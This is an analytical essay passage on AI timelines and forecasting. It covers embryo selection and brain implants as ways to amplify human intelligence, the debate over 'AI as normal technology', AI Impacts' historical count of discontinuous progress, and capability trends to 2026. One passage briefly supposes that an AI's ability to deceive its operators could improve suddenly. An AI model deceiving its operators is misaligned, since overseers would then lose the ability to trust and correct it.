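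If every round added as much as the first, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 58 points in two and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, since selection reduces the genetic variation available. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought such genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. However, nobody can check a polygenic score that far outside the human range, because it is based on the DNA of people within that range.

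The main technical obstacle, according to the reference article *Iterated embryo selection*, is turning human stem cells into sperm and eggs. Parents may also dislike having children who are less closely related to them, which would happen because a laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, or would have to spend much of its selection on removing harmful genes. Gwern guessed that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million and were more than ten years away. He thought their arrival could be one of the most important events in human history, but noted that everyone once expected human cloning, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

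A less ambitious method would use stem cells to make hundreds of eggs for one couple and select among the resulting embryos only once. Gwern thought this could raise a trait by one or two standard deviations, which for IQ is 15 to 30 points. He also thought that if current IVF patients alone used it, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. This method is probably the most plausible way for genetics to change who makes decisions about AI, though it would favour the children of people who could pay.

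### Benson-Tilsen's survey of stronger methods

Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he argued that nobody alive today can work out how to make AGI safely, and that humanity should create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. He estimates that this level of ability occurs naturally in about one person in a trillion.

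He first gave a reason to expect failure, which was that evolution would probably have already produced any simple change to the brain that made people cleverer without a drawback. He then listed ways around this. For example, modern people can feed a brain that needs more energy, and they have metal and electricity, which evolution never used. They can also select more strongly than evolution did.

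He considered changing the genes of an egg, sperm or early embryo the most promising method. The score he cites explains more than 12 per cent of the differences in IQ, so by his arithmetic, raising it by ten standard deviations should raise intelligence by about a third as much, or 50 points. At that rate, raising intelligence by his target of seven standard deviations would require raising the score by 21, or using a better score. The main unsolved problem is giving the edited or selected cell the right epigenomic state, which is the set of chemical marks that control which genes are active. An embryo needs the right marks to develop normally.

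Editing the genes of adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up. But many of the relevant genes act during childhood, and a treatment would have to reach billions of brain cells instead of a single cell. Benson-Tilsen put the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations. He dismissed most drugs, brain training and note-taking software as too weak to matter.

### Implants

Brain-computer interfaces would also work on adults, but so far they mostly restore abilities that people have lost. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes in her brain let her produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Elon Musk's company Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user, who was paralysed, had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers reached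 about 10 with a mouse. The implant gave him nearly the control that other people get from a mouse, which fits Bostrom's view that such devices can't easily compete with eyes, ears and hands.

Another of Benson-Tilsen's objections to connecting brains to computers is that nobody knows how to write a program that would send neurons anything useful for creative thought. He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons can already organise themselves around signals from other neurons. An implant might add fast links between distant regions of one brain, or join the brains of two people.

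Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks it would probably take more than a million to have a major effect on one person's problem-solving. Linking two people's brains might take fewer. A commenter on *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* set a higher standard for networking people: the bandwidth of the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the brain's two halves. The commenter guessed that Neuralink was about 100,000 times short of it. Adding electrodes would also do more damage, since current ones kill more neurons than they record.

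### Whether they would arrive in time

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) pointed out that a child selected as an embryo today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. More powerful methods, such as iterated selection, do not exist yet. If a laboratory created the first embryos by iterated selection in 2036, the children would begin their careers around 2060.

Many people who follow AI expect AGI well before then. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) could do harm, estimated that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Another commenter, who had researched enhancement intensively for a few years before switching to AI alignment, told Benson-Tilsen that there was not nearly enough time for even a single generation.

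In a 2026 *FAQ* on the timing objection, Benson-Tilsen wrote that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks no one should be confident that it will. Like Byrnes, he thinks current AI owes most of its abilities to copying what people have written, and he believes it is still far worse than people at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, which makes the gap in concepts look smaller than he suggests, though this is weaker evidence about how efficiently AI learns.

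He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably arrive first. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, they would prevent a catastrophe in the cases where AGI arrives in that decade. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the probability of preventing a catastrophe this way falls to about 1 per cent, which he still considers a very large benefit.

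This calculation assumes that AGI would be fatal without the enhanced people, that they would certainly succeed, and that work done now could bring them forward by a decade. The result also depends heavily on the annual chance of AGI. If that chance is 20 per cent, the benefit falls to about one part in 8,000. So the argument should appeal to people who think AI could be delayed for a long time, but much less to those who expect AGI within a few years.

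Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would be quicker than genetic enhancement without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from a vast number of people who already exist, whereas someone testing an implant or a drug might wait a year for a single result. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and any large gain might take years to show while the person learned to use it.

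His better argument is about a deliberate pause in AI development. He says a pause only provides time, which someone has to use to find a safe way to end it. If controlling AGI is too hard for people as they are, more capable people might solve the problem, or they might find better ways to enforce a ban or to get the benefits of AGI by other means. He adds that progress on enhancement could also weaken the case for racing to AGI, but presumably not by much, since many developers want money or power.

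Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gives a more general reason not to drop slow projects. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that because it is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive, different people should specialise in different timescales to create a mixed portfolio. He agreed that work on the near term has special advantages, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about the number of people in each field, asking whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third trying to speed up human enhancement.

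The reader who raised the timing objection preferred that people build safe AI first and then use it to develop enhancement far more quickly. That plan works only if unenhanced people can make AI safe, which Benson-Tilsen doubts. The reader also worried that brilliant people with bad motives might be as dangerous as AI, and suggested linking any subsidised enhancement to treatments that increase compassion.

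Brilliant people with ordinary motives could cause trouble too. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen asked whether enhancement would just produce more people capable of building dangerous AGI. He concluded that enhancement would probably help, but wrote in *New cause area* that he was not sure and was still thinking about it. The answer may depend on why AI has been delayed. If researchers are stuck because they lack a crucial idea, an unusually gifted generation could supply it and end the delay. If governments are enforcing a ban, the same people would have much less opportunity to build AGI and more reason to work on making it safe.

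## The view that there is no decisive technology, only gradual spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, without any single decisive invention. They reject the assumption, shared even by people who expect enhanced humans to come first, that AGI is the event everyone should prepare for. If they are right, today's AI is already an early part of the transformation rather than an intermediate technology.

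"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and whose effects depend on institutions as well as on the technology. It counts even major technologies such as electricity as "normal". The paper calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. It presents its forecast as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it.

### From a new method to a changed society

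Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, and Narayanan's slides on the essay give an example of each. A new method, such as a language model, gives computers a new capability. An application turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves. In adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. The example given for this stage is extreme personalisation.

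Methods can improve in months, but the two authors expect adoption and adaptation to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, whereas reforming an institution requires many people to act together and may not happen at all. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it, and a more capable computer would not remove the need for many people to act together.

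Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast methods become useful products. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because every round had to be safe on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

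A company can now release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI seems to spread faster than it does because people hear about each new use immediately and have to decide whether to adopt it.

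The forecast concerns AI's effects, so news about its capabilities has little bearing on the forecast. Proponents of this view warned readers against adopting it out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. AI's recent proofs in mathematics likewise don't affect the forecast. If whole industries reorganised themselves around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against it, so the economic record of 2025 and 2026 is a better test than any benchmark.

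Narayanan and Kapoor write in the subtitle of another essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. But they don't claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI they describe. They say they don't know what comes after it, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for computers. So they deny that a decisive technology is near enough to plan for, but they don't rule one out later.

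*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related difficulty. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that such systems would have to think much as people do, and questions why anyone would call them normal. On this reading, Narayanan expects something like AGI, as Christiano does, but thinks its arrival will matter less than its spread.

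### How factories took up electricity

The main historical support for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he looked to the electrification of American factories to explain why computers had done so little to raise measured productivity.

Inventors had a practical dynamo in the 1870s, and Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. Yet in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

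The delay had much to do with the factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand where its belts could reach them, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shaft. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this arrangement, either replacing the engine with a motor or using several motors to turn shorter shafts for groups of machines. This saved some power but changed little about how the work was done.

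In the 1920s factories adopted "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's analogy, quotes the economist Hal Varian on the benefits, which included lighter, more modular factories on a single floor. Without overhead shafts and belts, managers could also arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping its neighbours.

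Engineers understood these advantages long before most factories had them. David gave several reasons for the delay. A steam-powered plant that still worked was usually too valuable to scrap, so unit drive spread first in growing industries, which were putting up new buildings anyway. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper relative to other prices only between about 1914 and 1917. Architects and electrical engineers also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and training enough of them to do so took years.

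Electricity's effect on total productivity was therefore the share of production it drove multiplied by the productivity gain in that share. Suppose that electricity drives 5 per cent of production and makes that part only 10 per cent more productive because factories keep their old layout. Total productivity rises by half of 1 per cent, too little to notice. If electricity later drives half of production and redesigned plants gain 30 per cent, the total rises by 15 per cent, or thirty times as much. (The percentage gains are invented for the example.) In David's figures, annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and the growth in electric motors statistically accounted for roughly half of the difference. This is a correlation, so other changes in the 1920s may explain some of the increase attributed to motors.

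Steam and computers fit the same pattern. According to the IMF's magazine (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam noticeably raised British productivity only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine, because the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, recalls Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics; the gains arrived in the late 1990s.

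Other transitions need not take forty years. In a longer version of the paper, David stressed that the transition from one system to another is contingent and depends on its own history. Each cause he gave for the delay can be checked separately for AI. An office that adopts AI has no line shafts to scrap, and access to a model costs far less than a new factory. The shortage of people who know how to redesign the work looks much more like the one factories faced. Companies have job descriptions, contracts and approval procedures designed around human employees, and new firms without them may play the role that growing industries played in the 1910s.

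### Crude and expensive beginnings

Even a technology that everyone wants may at first work too poorly or cost too much to have a large effect. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote that early versions "are always crummy". They imagined AGIs that are as intelligent as people, advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, but need huge amounts of computing to run. Such systems would be AGI by most definitions but not transformative by the paper's, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour.

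Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions that must be met for AI to reach that standard by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, given the ones before it. The estimates ranged from 95 per cent for avoiding a severe depression to 16 per cent for getting running costs low enough. Their product is 0.4 per cent. If the cost condition were certain, the product would still be only 2.5 per cent, because nine moderately likely conditions rarely all hold. Slightly higher estimates for each condition would give a much larger result.

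They cited the failure to make a simulated roundworm crawl as a sign that AI's algorithms were missing something, but researchers have since made one crawl. They also thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100, so they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor only about the gap between having a working AI and seeing it change the economy.

They also made an exception for tasks that somebody needs to do only once, where they wrote that cost is irrelevant. Their example was designing a weapon that could wipe out humanity. Drexler's military commander, who wants one brilliant plan, is in the same position. High prices can limit the effects that require millions of copies of an AI, but they give little protection against what a rich government or company could do with a few.

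### Capability, deployment and transformation

Someone who asks when AGI will come may be asking about its invention, its use or its consequences. A review of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND separates these. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- capability existence, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it
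- operational deployment, when widely used products or working routines include the ability, but society as a whole has not yet felt much effect
- the onset of societal transformation, when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a significant scale

The table sets these beside the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor use, with rough counterparts from the history of factory electricity.

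| Narayanan and Kapoor | Example from AI | Counterpart in factories | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Dynamos and motors, 1870s | Capability |
| Applications | Code editors with AI | Power stations and factory motors, from the 1880s | Between capability and deployment |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Motors turning the old shafts, to about 1920 | Deployment |
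| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Plants built around unit drive, 1920s | Transformation |

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the first is predicting when the technology will exist and the second when it will transform work. Similarly, electric power had arrived by 1882 but had little effect on factories for a generation.

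In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, and it is not a reliable estimate of how long diffusion takes.

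The three stages also call for different responses. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it, so safety measures need to be based on what AI can do in the laboratory. Policies on jobs and education can wait for measurable effects in the economy, which leaves more time to adjust them.

The RAND researchers cite evidence that the productivity gains from electrification lagged its adoption by two to four decades, but they warn against assuming the same lag for AI. One reason they give is that software reaches users almost instantly, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that statistic, writing that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work and that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. The RAND researchers also argue that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment,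 which is harder to dismiss.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, develops that idea in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would overcome most of the obstacles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. It also disputes their account of how AI spreads now.

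The project's members think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings, pays millions of dollars and trains its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion just opens ChatGPT. The project's members cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Neither figure measures how often the AI changed what a doctor did, which would matter more.

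The project's members also doubt that safety worries slow adoption much. In 2025 the chatbot built into the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a company can be reckless with a chatbot, but weaker evidence about medical devices or aircraft, which regulators can forbid.

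Their most original argument is that AI can do much of the adapting that a new technology requires. A factory owner had to rebuild the plant to suit the motor, but a lawyer can give a task to a language model much as she would to a paralegal, and change little else. As the models improve, they could also redesign the procedures around them. The project's members even suggest that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Only this last suggestion assumes that superintelligence is possible, which is in dispute.

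Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck. If a court can hear only a limited number of cases a year, faster drafting may just lead both sides to write longer filings. They accept that AI will help people adapt, but they think the slowest steps depend on agreement among people, which better technology can't supply.

The two sides also disagree about where AI progress comes from. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing their views, contrasts progress that can be made in a laboratory with progress that needs feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much valuable knowledge comes only from real-world trials, such as tests of drugs or economic policies, and that societies will rightly limit how fast anyone runs them. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have taken so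 long because current AI learns inefficiently from data. A reader who had taught motorcycle riding doubted this explanation. He observed that beginners steer correctly without instruction, perhaps because evolution gave them the necessary reflexes, which an AI would have to acquire some other way.

Electricity may be a poor guide if AI speeds up invention itself. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish general-purpose technologies from "inventions in the method of invention", and say both have lasting effects on productivity growth. The dynamo powered workshops of every kind but did not design better dynamos. The AI Futures Project regards AI laboratories as the most important early users, and these laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called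 the model instrumental in creating itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology would still prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, but they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan described another limit to the argument from diffusion, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of the economy but not their views on safety. They explained that their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Their original essay also leaves out military AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a strong reason to expect gradual change in hospitals, law firms and factories, but a weak one where a small group can act alone,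 as in the laboratories and armies where most stories about a decisive technology are set.

A change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, so speed may also be the wrong thing to argue about. If AI takes forty years to replace human judgement in business and government, people living through it might not notice a sudden break, but the effects would still be unlike any that electricity had.

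### Philosophies of history

Shortly before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Fisher and Severini studied the wider dispute and concluded that it depends more on beliefs about history than on facts about AI. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making.

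Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot settle the three questions that divide the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. On the last question, they suggest that progress accelerates towards a singularity if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, and stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster. One of the economic studies they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

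Data may not settle the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis over whether technological progress will level off. Kurzweil holds that each technology levels off but a steeper one succeeds it, so progress as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too, along an S-shaped curve. The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Even when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 11 per cent higher, which is less than the error in any measure of human progress. Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

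Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts over centuries. Their conclusion applies less well to the argument over diffusion, whose participants disagree about several measurable things, such as how many working hours involve AI and whether companies that use it reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI's forecasting ability would stop at the human level, and a forecasting tournament could show who is right.

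Beliefs about history can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini warn that governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. They add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. They want people to treat AI as a normal technology partly because they think this will help keep it one.

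## Whether technology arrives in jumps

Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect AI capabilities to jump, while Christiano expects them to rise steadily. Both sides point to cases from the history of technology, but a few well-chosen cases can support either view. Researchers at AI Impacts, including Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo, therefore tried to count how often jumps happen.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

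AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) listed inventions that might have caused sudden progress, such as the cotton gin. For each invention, it chose measures that the invention should have improved, gathered historical data, and extended the earlier trend to see how many years early the new figure had arrived. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

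The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Some of these trends were so noisy or patchy that a large departure meant little, so they also judged whether each jump clearly broke with what came before. Twelve trends had a clear jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events caused these jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
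|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
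| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and it lost money for years.

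### Nuclear explosives and the first cable

The standard measure of an explosive's power is how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then raised it to about 4,500. The first rise was two doublings, at about 500 years each. The second was about 11 doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts used more exact figures and got about 7,000 years.

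The number is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Even an explosive twice as powerful as its predecessors would have counted as a 500-year jump.

The first atomic bombs do not, however, appear to have made explosive power suddenly cheaper. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars, while building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs made by 1946 raises this to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, it shows that a smooth trend in one measure can hide a sudden change in effect. Someone who tracked only the cost of explosive power would have noticed nothing remarkable in 1945, when a single aircraft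 became able to destroy a city.

A narrow measure can exaggerate a jump, as it does for the first transatlantic cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters. The cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed within weeks. A broader measure multiplies the amount of information a system can carry by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which has some uncorrected errors, uses this measure and reports no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

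### What the count is worth

The study's main result is a base rate for large, clear jumps in a single measure. On average, each trend had one per thousand years of its history. At that rate, a given measure has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in any decade, though trends that go back to antiquity lower the figure. These jumps made up 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. After the study, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed.

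AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed sudden and offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, Discover Magazine reported. It therefore treats its count as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Several famous inventions caused no jump in the measures the group tried. Deaths from syphilis in the United States, for instance, were already falling fast before penicillin could have been widely used.

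The distribution of jumps gives some support to Christiano's view. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Jumps were also rarer in measures close to the real purpose of the work. Developers put enormous effort into making AI generally useful, so its general usefulness should improve fairly smoothly. An ability that nobody is trying to improve, such as deceiving an AI's operators, might be more prone to jumps.

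Some jumps were also foreseeable. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed nonstop. Once one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump. Similarly, the new kind of AI in Byrnes's scenario would improve for a while below the level of language models, but nobody would know which obscure project to plot.

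Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

### The comparison with human intelligence

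The base rate of jumps in technologies such as ships and explosives is useful for forecasting AI only if AI is like them. Yudkowsky uses a different precedent by comparing humans with chimpanzees: the only previous appearance of general intelligence.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* develops the answer that Christiano also gave, that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper in the short term rather than for science or technology. It is unclear that humans were far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. If this is right, engineers who aim directly at human-like abilities should be able to build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is like a person but somewhat worse. Language models fit this expectation reasonably well, since they wrote passable essays years before they could solve open problems in mathematics.

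The researchers also suggest that humans may owe their success more to groups than to individual brains, because language lets one person's discovery spread to everyone. If so, the sudden change was in culture. AI trained on human writing already has much of what that culture produced, so it may not get a second boost of the same kind.

This answer weakens the comparison but does not refute it. Evolution left a valuable change undiscovered because it was selecting for something else, and human engineers could do the same. If nearly every laboratory is improving language models while the most important algorithm is of another kind, as Byrnes believes, discovering that algorithm could produce a jump.

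Another reply is that the study leaves out the kind of case that matters. AI Impacts excludes measures that start at zero, because the first scooter would otherwise count as an infinite jump in the number of scooters. Perhaps the first AGI will likewise introduce a powerful ability that did not exist before. The researchers answer that such an ability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit, and that such jumps are rare. They regard the question as open and say a counterexample would make them take the argument more seriously.

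### AI's record to late 2026

The longest record comes from chess. The rating of the best program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. The most striking departure from the trend was in 2008, when the rating was four years ahead of it.

To measure more general ability, the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The new trend line also starts nearly 5 points above the old one, which by AI Impacts' method is a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate.

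Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this pattern was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the measures: the index, a collection of mathematics tests, and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of this length, so a straight line on its graph means the length doubles at regular intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche*.

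The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works well, so progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

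Several curves that keep bending upwards fitted nearly as well as the two lines. The record to 2026 therefore shows a change of slope with a small step, but it is not enough to tell whether AI sped up once or is still speeding up. The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the index accelerated in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, and that task length accelerated in October.

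A jump equal to nine months of progress is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires, but that threshold is almost impossible to reach in a field moving this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. AI could therefore improve suddenly enough to cause widespread alarm without meeting the threshold.

One recent result does seem to have broken with expectations. Researchers had estimated how long a task AI could do without writing out any reasoning, and their median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length for OpenAI's 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so this level may have arrived about three years early. However, the model scored close to the maximum on the tests, and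 the full range of the estimate is 8 minutes to an hour. If the true length is near the low end, the forecast was off by much less.

A single model is also weak evidence of a new trend. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* about a striking result on tasks in which AI acts as an agent. The result might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer could not repeat.

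The price of reaching a given test score has fallen even faster than scores have risen. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that this price has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, or by an average of 13 across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Competition between sellers accounts for some of the drop. Averages over so few years show how fast prices are falling, but they are weak evidence of whether the fall is smooth.

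### Sudden results from steady progress

Results on particular tests look much more abrupt than the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The mathematics that researchers use to combine tests explains how both can be true. In Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

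chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a describes how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose that a is 0.5 for every question in a test. A model 6 points below the test's difficulty then scores 5 per cent, a model at that level scores 50 per cent, and one 6 points above scores 95 per cent. At 14 points a year, AI would go from failing nearly all of the test to passing nearly all of it in about ten months. At 6 points a year it would take two years. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the climb slower.

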